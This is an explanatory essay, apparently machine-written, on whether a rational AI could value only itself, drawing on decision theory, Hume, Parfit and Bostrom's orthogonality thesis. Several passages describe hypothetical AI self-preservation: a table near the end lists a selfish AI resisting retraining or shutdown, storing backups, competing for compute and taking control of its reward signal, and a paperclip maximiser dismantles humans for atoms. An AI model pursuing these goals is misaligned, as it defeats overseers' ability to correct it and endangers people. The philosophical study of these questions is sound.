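# Can a rational AI value only itself? Self-centred goals, rationality and the independence of intelligence from final goals

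## What it means to be rational, and what it means to value only oneself

In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a computer program. Moral philosophers have long asked whether an agent could reason faultlessly while caring only about itself. The question now also applies to AI, because developers may build agents far more capable than people, with goals that need not resemble human ones. If good reasoning alone led an agent to care about others, a sufficiently capable AI would come to care about them regardless of what its developers intended. Otherwise, that care would need another source.

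People easily confuse this question with rational egoism, the doctrine that an action is rational if and only if it maximises the agent's own interest. Under rational egoism, selfishness is rationally required and altruists are making a mistake. One can reject the doctrine and still think that selfish agents make no mistake. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because "rational" has several meanings and "selfish" covers agents that want quite different things.

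### Final goals, means and mere means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone who takes a night job only to pay for a violin wants the job instrumentally, and would quit if they inherited the money. Many things are both kinds of goal. Most people, for example, want good health for its own sake and for what it lets them do.

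The same distinction applies to how people regard each other. A householder uses a plumber as a means to fix a leak, and the plumber uses the householder as a means to earn an income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* adds the examples of waiters and customers, and professors and students, and describes such dealings as often permissible. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who popularized the phrase, objected only to using people *merely* as a means. In his example, a borrower promises to repay a loan without intending to, so the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is really doing. Kant thought that reason itself demands that we instead treat people as ends in themselves, beings whose value does not depend on their use to anyone.

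Philosophers still disagree about what "merely" adds to the idea of using someone as a means. One proposal is that an agent uses someone merely as a means when that person has no chance to refuse, but this would condemn a passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, offered a rough definition on which we use people merely as a means if we use them and also regard them as tools, ignoring their well-being and moral claims and treating them in whatever way best serves our aims. Parfit imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way but pays for his coffee like anybody else. The gangster seems to do nothing wrong in buying the coffee, which is a difficulty for Kant's view that treating people merely as a means is always wrong.

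For a question about what an agent values, though, a definition based on attitude is more useful. An agent treats others merely as a means if it gives their interests and consent no weight except as they affect its own goals. Such an agent can still behave impeccably as long as doing so serves its goals. It may also have no use for other people. On some accounts, an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who is in the way and contributes nothing to the rescue. An agent that gives others no weight may find them useful, in the way or irrelevant, depending on its goals.

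### Three senses of "rational"

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing effective means to one's final goals, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates its absence with a case from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Although none of his beliefs is false, he never takes the means he knows his goal requires.

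*Coherence* is consistency among an agent's attitudes, and many philosophers call it structural rationality. Someone is incoherent if they intend to shop for groceries today, believe that this requires getting on the bicycle now, and do not intend to get on the bicycle. The fault is in how these attitudes combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that observers can recognise such a fault without knowing the person's circumstances, and even if they disagree about whether the goal is worth pursuing. Decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, express coherence as axioms about preferences.

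The singing man is both incoherent and ineffective, but an agent can be one without the other. A woman who wants a gin and tonic, and wrongly believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin, is coherent as she mixes her drink, but her chosen means will not get her what she wants. Conversely, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by staying incoherent, and may save some mental effort.

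*Responsiveness to reasons* is more demanding. It means wanting and doing what there is good reason to want and do. When we call it irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race, we usually mean that there are strong reasons against the bet, not that the gambler's attitudes clash. Philosophers call this substantive rationality, and an example adapted from Stephen Darwall shows why they distinguish it from coherence. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it would be odd to infer that Jo has a strong reason to use a cleaver, as though people could create reasons for atrocities by planning them. Jo could restore coherence just as well by giving up the intention to kill Jay.

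An agent whose only final goal is its own good is rational by the instrumental standard to the extent that it is good at getting what it wants, because that standard applies only to means. It also seems to meet the standard of coherence, since consistent selfishness contains no obvious conflict, though some philosophers have argued that it contains a hidden one. Whether it meets the standard of reasons depends on what reasons there are, and theories differ on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will start it. According to desire-based theories, he ought to press the button, because people ought to do what best satisfies their strongest intrinsic desires. According to value-based theories, reasons for ultimate ends come from what is valuable independently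 of anyone's desires, so presumably he ought not to press it.

The theories split the same way over whether a selfish agent is fully rational. If reasons depend on desires, an agent with no desires about others has no reason to consider them for their own sake. But if other lives have value regardless of what the agent wants, it fails to recognise reasons it has, and so is less than fully rational, however clever it is.

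Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Broome, reserve the word "rational" for coherence. One argument for this uses the example of Lois, who doesn't know that her fish contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Defenders of the wider usage answer that rationality only requires people to respond to reasons that their evidence makes available. They can also point out that most philosophers who study knowledge call it irrational to believe something against one's evidence. The disagreement is partly about words, since Scanlon and Broome accept that a coherent agent can miss some reasons. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a selfish AI and still disagree about whether to call it rational.

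### Four agents that are easy to confuse

Some simple notation helps to sort the agents. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent a coherent set of preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Let *S* measure how well things go for the agent itself, *O* how well they go for everyone else, and *P* the number of paperclips in existence, and suppose that

U = a·S + b·O + c·P.

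Actual preferences need not add up so neatly, but the weights *a*, *b* and *c* are enough to tell the four apart.

For an **egoist**, *a* is positive and *b* and *c* are zero. Its preferences are self-regarding, meaning that they depend only on what happens to it. It considers other people when they raise or lower *S*, and it may be charming to them for that reason. It has no wish to see them suffer.

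In a **hostile agent**, *b* is negative, so the agent gives others' interests negative weight. It ranks outcomes higher the worse they are for others, and it values that harm for its own sake. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, called this motive malice and distinguished it from egoism. An egoist harms people when it benefits from doing so. A hostile agent will accept a loss to itself in order to do harm, and if *b* is large enough in magnitude compared with *a*, it will accept its own ruin. Strictly speaking, it does not treat its victims merely as a means, because their suffering is among its final goals.

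The **paperclip maximiser** is a thought experiment that has become a standard example in writing on AI risk. Its *a* and *b* are zero, and its *c* is positive. Bostrom mentions it along with machines that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi. The goal is meant to be absurd, but such an agent is imaginable because working out how to serve its goal takes no special kind of thinking. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to suppose that aliens credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for each paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many, and would remember to eat and to do useful research along the way. The maximiser does the same planning without being paid. If it takes a human being apart for the atoms, it does so because it has calculated that this leads to more paperclips, without making any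 judgement about the worth of human life.

Such an agent does not value itself either, although it would probably defend itself. Bostrom explains that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around to act. It therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no final value on surviving. For software, which can copy itself or move to another machine, the survival of one particular copy need not matter much, as long as something with the same final goal carries on. The maximiser would let itself be scrapped for a successor that would make more paperclips, while an egoist would refuse. In most other circumstances the two would act alike, so an AI's resistance to being switched off does not by itself show that the AI cares about itself.

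The last type is the **self-favouring agent**, for which *a* is larger than *b* and both are positive. If *a* is ten and *b* is one, it accepts a loss of one unit to itself only when others gain more than ten. Most people are presumably something like this. Such an agent puts itself first, but it also values the interests of others directly, not merely as a means. An argument that refutes the egoist may not apply to it.

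Two imaginary choices separate all four, supposing that neither has any side effects and that the hostile agent cares about nothing except harm.

| Agent | Harm a stranger, at no cost or benefit to itself | Be scrapped in favour of a successor that makes more paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | Indifferent | Refuses |
| Hostile agent | Does it | Accepts only if the successor would do more harm to others |
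| Paperclip maximiser | Indifferent | Accepts |
| Self-favouring agent | Declines | Refuses, unless others gain enough by it |

The stranger has little protection in the two cases marked "indifferent", because the egoist would do the harm for a trivial benefit and the maximiser would do it for a single extra paperclip.

### Hume's claim and Bostrom's thesis

The view that reason gives no grounds for objecting to any of these agents goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *Of the will and direct passions*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reasoning either traces relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without that wish the sum would not move him to act. Learning that one thing causes another also leaves us unmoved if we are indifferent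 to both. Hume concluded that reason alone never produces an act of will. He inferred that it cannot oppose a passion either (his word covers desires and emotions generally), since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason alone produces none. This is the sense in which he called reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot contradict the facts. A belief represents the world and can get it wrong, but a passion no more represents the world than being thirsty does. We may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose means that will not achieve the end, and even then the error belongs to the judgement. It is therefore not contrary to reason, Hume wrote, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He added that it is no more contrary to reason to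 choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits to be one's own lesser good to the greater. His argument therefore supports rational egoism no more than it supports the opposite view.

Later philosophers gave Hume's name to the view that instrumental rationality is the only practical rationality, but he may not have held it. According to a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard, Hume doubted that desires, intentions or actions could be reasonable or unreasonable at all. The man singing on the windowsill has no false beliefs, so by Hume's standard he makes no error of reason.

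Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, sounds like an updated version of Hume's claim. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. Bostrom also says that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

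Hume's claim is about what reason can do and what counts as a failure of reason, while Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist. Bostrom deliberately chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality", and by "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. To illustrate the difference, he borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his thesis requires only that the man could still be a superb planner.

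The thesis can also hold if Hume was wrong. Suppose that some beliefs, such as beliefs about what is morally right, motivate by themselves. An agent might have other standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a descriptive claim about the range of possible minds, which implies nothing about whether all goals are equally justified. A philosopher who holds that a fully rational agent must value others can therefore accept the thesis, provided that full rationality requires more than intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Hume's claim removes one objection to the thesis but does not establish it. If some law of minds tied great intelligence to particular desires, the thesis would be false, and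 Hume could still say that reason did not produce those desires.

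## What the axioms of rational choice demand of an agent's preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known axioms of coherence in 1944. If these axioms limited what an agent may want, selfishness or cruelty might be a kind of inconsistency.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The axioms apply to certain outcomes and also to lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. An agent *weakly prefers* A to B if it finds A at least as good as B, and is *indifferent* if it also finds B at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives formal versions of these four axioms:

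- *Completeness*: for any A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- *Independence*: if the agent weakly prefers A to B, it also weakly prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C, whatever C is.

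Philosophers have objected to all of the axioms. Many reject completeness because they think a rational person need not be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other axioms. Continuity implies that an agent would risk any disaster for a small gain if the risk were tiny enough. Many people say they would never risk death for ten dollars, but they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

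The French economist Maurice Allais devised the famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 66% chance of $2,400, common to both options, is replaced by a 66% chance of nothing. Independence implies that this replacement should not affect which option a person prefers. These disputes are about risk and comparability, and they arise in the same way whether the prizes go to the agent or to a stranger.

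Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function *u*. To calculate a lottery's expected utility, multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

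The proof assigns a utility of 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. For each other outcome, continuity implies that there is a lottery between the best and the worst that the agent finds equally good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence lets us replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery. If the agent treats lotteries over lotteries as the simple lotteries they amount to, the complicated lottery reduces to a single overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers whichever lottery makes that chance higher.

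The converse of the theorem also holds, and it matters more for selfishness. If an agent assigns numbers to outcomes and ranks lotteries by the expected value of those numbers, its preferences will satisfy all four axioms, whatever the numbers are. The outcomes A, B and C can be anything, including someone else's misery or a pile of paperclips.

### Three coherent agents

Suppose an agent must choose among three outcomes, each written as (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the agent's payoff and *y* is somebody else's. Outcome A is (6, 0), B is (5, 5) and C is (4, −6).

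| Agent | Utility function | A (6, 0) | B (5, 5) | C (4, −6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | u = x | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Hostile | u = x − 2y | 6 | −5 | 16 | C |
| Benevolent | u = x + y | 6 | 10 | −2 | B |

Compared with A, the hostile agent gives up two units of its own payoff to make the other party lose six. Its ranking is as orderly as the other two, though the choice may be appalling. It also handles risk consistently. It would exchange a certain A for a gamble between C and B if the chance of C exceeded 11/21, a little over half. The benevolent agent would exchange a certain A for a gamble between B and C if the chance of B exceeded two thirds.

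The payoffs here are something like money, not utilities. The theorem gives each agent its own utility scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit, so it provides no way to add one person's utility to another's. An agent that wants to weigh its own welfare against other people's must get the relative weights from somewhere else. The axioms do not favour a weight of one on others' welfare over a weight of zero or minus two.

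The axioms can seem connected to self-interest because a popular argument for them is that an agent who violates them can be led to lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to trade B for A. It now has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Gustafsson defends every axiom with arguments of this kind.

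Nobody could do this to the agents in the table. The self-regarding agent would pay to move from C to B and from B to A, and would then refuse every further trade. The hostile agent would stop at C and the benevolent agent at B. But a donor who cares only about helping others might prefer funding famine relief to funding a hospital, the hospital to a school, and the school to famine relief. A broker who charged a dollar per switch could then take the whole donation.

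A money pump exploits a cycle in preferences, and generous preferences can contain cycles just as selfish ones can. The argument does not assume that the victim cares about being rich. The donor minds losing the money because it would have fed somebody. The loss is a sign of irrationality because it leaves the donor worse off by the donor's own standards, whatever those are.

### Why utility is not self-interest

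Economists have nevertheless often treated rational people as self-interested. *Rational Fools*, by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977), traces this habit to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent is moved only by self-interest. Edgeworth himself thought this was unrealistic, and considered most actual people to be impure egoists with some concern for the general good.

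Sen argued that a play on definitions later made the assumption of self-interest look unavoidable. When someone chooses *x* over *y*, economists say that the person has revealed a preference for *x*. They then define the person's utility as a number that is higher for preferred options. On these definitions, everyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant", as Sen put it. "Own utility" here means only the numbers that represent a person's choices, not personal benefit. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger maximises her utility in this sense, even if the operation leaves her worse off.

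Sen saw little point in arguing over the proper definition of "rational", but he thought that reserving the word for self-interest was arbitrarily narrow. He also complained that economists expected a single preference ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent but would still be "a bit of a fool".

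Sen's own account separates three motives, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, that is sympathy. You act from commitment if hearing about it doesn't affect your own welfare but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong. Sen regarded sympathy as egoistic in one important respect, because the sympathetic person's own welfare is at stake. An agent that helped others only to relieve its own distress would still be self-regarding, and it might be just as happy with a pill that removed the distress. An observer could not tell which motive the agent had from the consistency of its choices.

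### Testing whether generosity is consistent

When Sen wrote his article, researchers had made very few systematic attempts to test whether people's everyday choices are consistent. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people's choices about giving are consistent, using 176 volunteers from economics courses. Each student made eight or eleven decisions, dividing 40 to 100 tokens each time between themselves and an anonymous other student. A token was worth one to four points, often more to one student than to the other, so the price of generosity varied. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

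GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is a consistency condition on such choices. Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth one point if she keeps it and two if she passes it on. She keeps 50 points and gives 20. In a second decision, each of her 60 tokens is worth two points if kept and one if passed on, and she keeps 20 points and gives 50. Each time, she could have chosen the other division and had 15 tokens left over. She therefore appears to prefer each division to the other, and no utility function that always values extra points could explain both choices. GARP rules out contradictions like this, including those that run through a longer chain of choices. With simple budgets like these, choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

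Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the three related axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked. For 15 of those 18, changing the budgets by at most 5% would have removed the inconsistency. The students were unlikely to have passed by chance. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people choosing at random, 78% violated all three axioms over eight decisions. When they created simulated students by shuffling together the real students' choices, 76% were inconsistent.

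About 23% of the real students were perfectly selfish, which fits u = x. Another 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave every token to whoever would get more from it, which fits u = x + y. The rest fitted these types less exactly. Students also gave less when giving cost more. With 60 tokens to divide, they passed on an average of 19.4 when giving a point cost them half a point, and 12.7 when it cost them two. *Giving according to GARP* (Eckel, 2021) credits the experiment with establishing that people respond to the price of giving much as shoppers respond to the price of goods.

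A perfectly selfish student passes this test automatically, because he keeps everything every time and so cannot contradict himself. Generous students had more chances to choose inconsistently, but nearly all of them were consistent. The decisions involved no gambles, so they tested whether the students ranked outcomes consistently, but not whether their preferences satisfied independence or continuity. The stakes were also small, and all the participants were economics students.

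Andreoni and Miller also looked for spite. In one session, 34 students received fixed divisions of points and chose what each point would be worth to both parties, from nothing to ten cents. A student with 10 points facing someone with 130 could take $1 and let the other have $13, or cut the value to six cents, which left the student with 60 cents and the other with $7.80. Eight students made a cut like this at least once, and only four of those eight made choices that fit a single well-behaved preference. Students mostly made cuts when they had fewer points than the other person, and only one reduced the value to zero, so envy or a dislike of unfairness explains the cuts better than malice does.

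### Which differences between outcomes count

Andreoni and Miller chose to describe outcomes as pairs of payoffs, so two outcomes with the same payoffs count as the same outcome. The inconsistent student in the example could object that giving 50 points is nobler when she must give up more of her own points to do it. The two gifts would then be different outcomes, and she would not have contradicted herself.

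The same move can be made against transitivity. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and so forms cyclic preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, "car A when C is the alternative" needs its own description, and the cycle disappears. Otherwise, the buyer's preferences should be transitive.

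But if any difference can separate two outcomes, an agent can explain away every cycle like this, and transitivity would rule nothing out. Filipović discusses this worry in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, and Broome turned it into an argument against followers of Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preference can be irrational, from moderate ones, who agree about individual preferences but think some combinations are irrational. The moderate view is natural for someone who accepts the axioms and also thinks people may want anything.

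Broome argues that the moderate Humean view is unstable. For transitivity to constrain anyone's preferences, the moderate Humean must say that some differences between outcomes cannot justify a preference. This means calling some individual preferences irrational, such as preferring one of two outcomes that differ only in some trivial way. James Dreier, in *Rational preference*, also argues that the axioms constrain nobody until we have settled how to tell outcomes apart, although he is strongly attracted to Hume's view.

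One possible reply is to observe the agent's preferences and describe outcomes in whatever way accounts for them most simply as a whole. This would rule out a distinction invented to excuse a single apparently irrational choice, without anyone having to judge which preferences are reasonable. It is less clear that the method would work for an agent whose preferences are peculiar throughout.

Even if Broome is right, his argument does little to show that egoism is irrational, because the self-regarding agent in the table does not have cyclic preferences. To call that agent irrational, we would need to claim that "it happens to me rather than to her" is one of the differences that cannot justify a preference. A rational agent would then have to be indifferent between (6, 0) and (0, 6). That would be a substantial moral claim presented as a rule of consistency, and it would need its own argument.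 It would also imply that nearly everyone is irrational, since most people who care about others still favour themselves somewhat.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays and the coherent Caligula

*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the philosopher Sharon Street, defends Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, even though a day of the week seems a better candidate for a difference that cannot justify a preference. Street begins by asking what exactly this man is like.

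On one reading, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets what he arranged earlier. As the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, his earlier selves then act against the interests of his Tuesday self. A trader could exploit him by charging a dollar on Monday to move Wednesday's pain to Tuesday, then far more on Tuesday to move it back. His preferences conflict over the week, even though they can satisfy all four axioms at any one moment.

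On the other reading, he never minds his Tuesday pains, even while he has them. That removes the conflict, but pain that somebody does not mind at all is hardly agony, and it is much less obvious that he is making a mistake. The blog post argues that there is a third interpretation. For instance, he might suffer on Tuesdays as anyone would and still see no reason to have planned differently.

Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, imagined a more dangerous character: an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. He has thought his aims through, has no conflicting desires and makes no errors about the facts. He is like the hostile agent but has no aims other than hostile ones, and he satisfies the axioms for the same reason.

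Street calls such figures ideally coherent eccentrics, and holds that they are possible and not irrational. She thinks we find this hard to believe because we picture an ordinary person with one strange desire added, who would be in conflict with himself. If we imagine in detail a creature whose whole outlook supports the desire, it seems utterly alien but not confused. Street accepts that Caligula therefore has reason to torture people. Everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, and they can call him cruel without calling him irrational.

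Parfit rejected this view in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whether or not they have that desire. The man who ignores Tuesdays knows what he will feel, and feeling it on a Tuesday does not make it less bad. If reasons depended on desires, a person who did not care about being burned tomorrow would have no reason to avoid it, which Parfit could not believe. By the same reasoning, the suffering of Caligula's victims gives Caligula a reason to stop, whatever he wants.

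Parfit and Street can agree that Caligula is coherent, but they dispute whether he fails to respond to reasons. An argument against the man who ignores Tuesdays may not apply to Caligula. The man who ignores Tuesdays makes an arbitrary exception, and perhaps goals should avoid arbitrary exceptions, just as scientific theories should. Caligula's goal contains no exceptions, since he wants everyone else to suffer on every day of the week.

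## What "itself" refers to for an AI, and whether a selfish goal would last

An egoist wants things to go well for itself, so its goal is only as definite as the word "itself". People rarely need to ask what the word refers to, because each person has one body and one stream of memories. But an AI's operators can pause it, edit it or run many copies of it at once, so an AI that valued only itself would need some view about which versions and copies counted as itself.

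### Six candidates for the self

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the program responds. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) asks which entity would be the person if a model such as GPT-4 qualified as one. Each copy of the weights might be a separate individual, or all the copies might be one individual. If developers trained one copy slightly further, it might or might not become a new individual. Ward leaves open whether these questions have definite answers.

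A selfish AI would behave differently depending on the answer, and there are more candidates than the weights.

| What the AI counts as itself | What valuing only that would lead it to do |
|---|---|
| The weights, meaning these exact numbers | Resist further training, which changes the numbers, and store backups, without caring much whether anyone runs them |
| One running instance on particular machines | Resist anyone who tries to stop it, even if identical instances continue elsewhere, and compete with them for computing power |
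| One conversation | Prolong the conversation, and ignore anything that happens after it ends |
| The trained character, meaning the personality that training produced | Accept new weights or a new machine if the character carries over, and resist training that would alter it |
| The line of successors | Help to build the next version, and make way for it |
| The reward signal, a score that developers use in training to reinforce behaviour | Take control of whatever sets the score, and stop anyone from lowering it |

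Suppose an operator ends a conversation and retrains the model the next day. An AI that identified with the conversation would object only to the conversation ending, while one that identified with its weights would object only to the retraining. So an AI that lets people switch it off may still be an egoist, because it may identify with its weights, which a shutdown leaves intact.

The reward signal is an odd thing to call a self, but an AI that valued only its own reward would be selfish much as a person who valued only their own pleasure would be. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses a machine with a memory unit that records its progress towards some goal. The machine discovers that it can raise the recorded number directly, which AI researchers call wireheading. Miller and colleagues think we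 should then conclude that we were wrong about the machine's final goal, which was always to raise the number, and that progress was a means to it. But a system trained with rewards may not adopt the reward as its goal, as Ward points out.

### Copying an agent that wants "my resources"

Selfish preferences are usually indexical, which means that their content includes a word like "I", "here" or "now". The philosopher John Perry gave an example of what such words add. He saw that someone in a shop was leaving a trail of sugar, but he had no reason to check his own shopping until he realised that he was the one leaving it. Ward describes a similar case, in which an AI knows that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but sends none because it does not know that it is such a system. Without this sort of knowledge about itself, an AI could have a selfish goal and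 be unable to act on it.

Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, argues that indexical preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice once we specify their content properly, using David Lewis's account of attitudes that people have towards themselves as themselves. On this approach, wanting money to go to me differs from wanting it to go to a person who fits a certain description, even if I am that person.

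Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise "my resources", and its operator makes an exact duplicate. Both programs contain the same words, but "my" refers to a different machine in each. A commenter on Wei Dai's blog post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares this to a memory address, which points to different data if someone moves it to a computer with different files. The two agents are identical but have different goals, so if one spare processor becomes available, they will compete for it. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser would not conflict in this way, because "paperclips" means the same thing in both.

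Another comment under Dai's post gives an example that shows what the original agent should think about this. After the copying, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The example works equally well with resources. Before the copying, the original prefers that the chooser give the other copy two units, as long as it regards both copies as its future. If it adds up what the copies will have, two is better than one. If it instead thinks of itself as having an even chance of becoming either copy, it expects one unit on average if the chooser gives and half a unit if the chooser takes. After the copying, however, the chooser knows which copy it is and can have either one unit or nothing, so it takes the unit.

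If both copies face this choice, the result is worse for each of them:

| | Right gives | Right takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Left gives** | Left 2, Right 2 | Left 0, Right 3 |
| **Left takes** | Left 3, Right 0 | Left 1, Right 1 |

Left gets one more unit by taking, whatever Right does, and the same is true for Right. So both take, and each gets one unit when it could have had two.

The original can foresee all this, and it serves its current goal better by changing that goal before noon from "my resources" to something like "the resources of all the copies made from me today". Both copies then inherit the new goal, and both give. After noon, neither copy has the same reason to make the change alone, because it would give away two units and could not count on getting anything back.

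This reasoning depends on what the original counts as itself. If it identifies only with the instance on its present machine, it does not want to share equally with a duplicate. It would prefer a duplicate that works for the original, so it still has a reason not to pass on the goal "my resources" unchanged. Some theories of rational choice also imply that exact copies should cooperate without changing their goals.

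The shared goal is not much better for anyone else. It gives weight to the copies and none to outsiders, so the two agents are in effect a single egoist. Outsiders might even be worse off, since they could no longer exploit conflicts between the copies.

### Fission, and why identity may not be what matters

Parfit discussed a human version of the copying problem, known as fission. In his example, surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He cannot be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one. But if only one half had survived, we would probably say that the man had survived with it, and it is hard to believe that he dies because the other half survives too. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character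 and intention, rather than identity. This continuity can connect one person to two later people, and it can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

An egoist that accepts this has to decide how far its concern extends. It can value every later agent that is continuous with it, which leads to the shared goal described above, or it can value copies less the more they differ from what it was. The goal "my resources" doesn't specify which, because the question never comes up in ordinary life.

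A case with numbers shows how much is left open. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one agent, and if it lands tails, it creates two identical ones in separate rooms. No agent learns how the coin fell. The machine offers each agent, at a price of *x* dollars, a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. Consider three agents that might receive this offer:

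- The first regards whichever agent wakes up as itself. It expects to lose *x* half the time and gain 1 − *x* half the time, so it will pay up to 50 cents.
- The second regards only one of the two possible people as itself, and does not care about worlds where that person never exists. That person certainly exists if the coin lands tails, but has only an even chance of existing if it lands heads. The agent therefore counts a 1/4 chance of losing *x* and a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 − *x*, and it will pay up to about 67 cents.
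- The third adds up the winnings of all the copies. It counts a 1/2 chance of losing *x* and a 1/2 chance of gaining twice 1 − *x*, so it will also pay up to about 67 cents.

The first two are both egoists, and they would be indistinguishable in a world without copying. Armstrong (2011), who developed Anthropic Decision Theory for problems like this, holds that the right decision depends on how much an agent cares about its copies, and that the facts about the coin and the rooms do not determine it.

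Some philosophers go further and use such puzzles to argue against selfishness itself. The Stanford University lecture *Can you be selfish without a self?* discusses Parfit's argument using a *Star Trek* transporter, which destroys the traveller's body while scanning it, and verses by the Buddhist philosopher Shantideva. Shantideva thought it was a mistake to believe that the person who suffers later will be me. If I protect that person anyway, I seem to have no grounds for ignoring the suffering of others.

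The egoist can also respond by caring less about its future. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, when we judge rationality, the relation between two moments in one person's life is not importantly different from the relation between moments in two people's lives. An agent that accepted this could treat its later self as well or as badly as it treats others. Fission weakens the case for favouring one's own future, but it doesn't by itself make an agent care about others.

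### Freezing or rewinding a selfish goal

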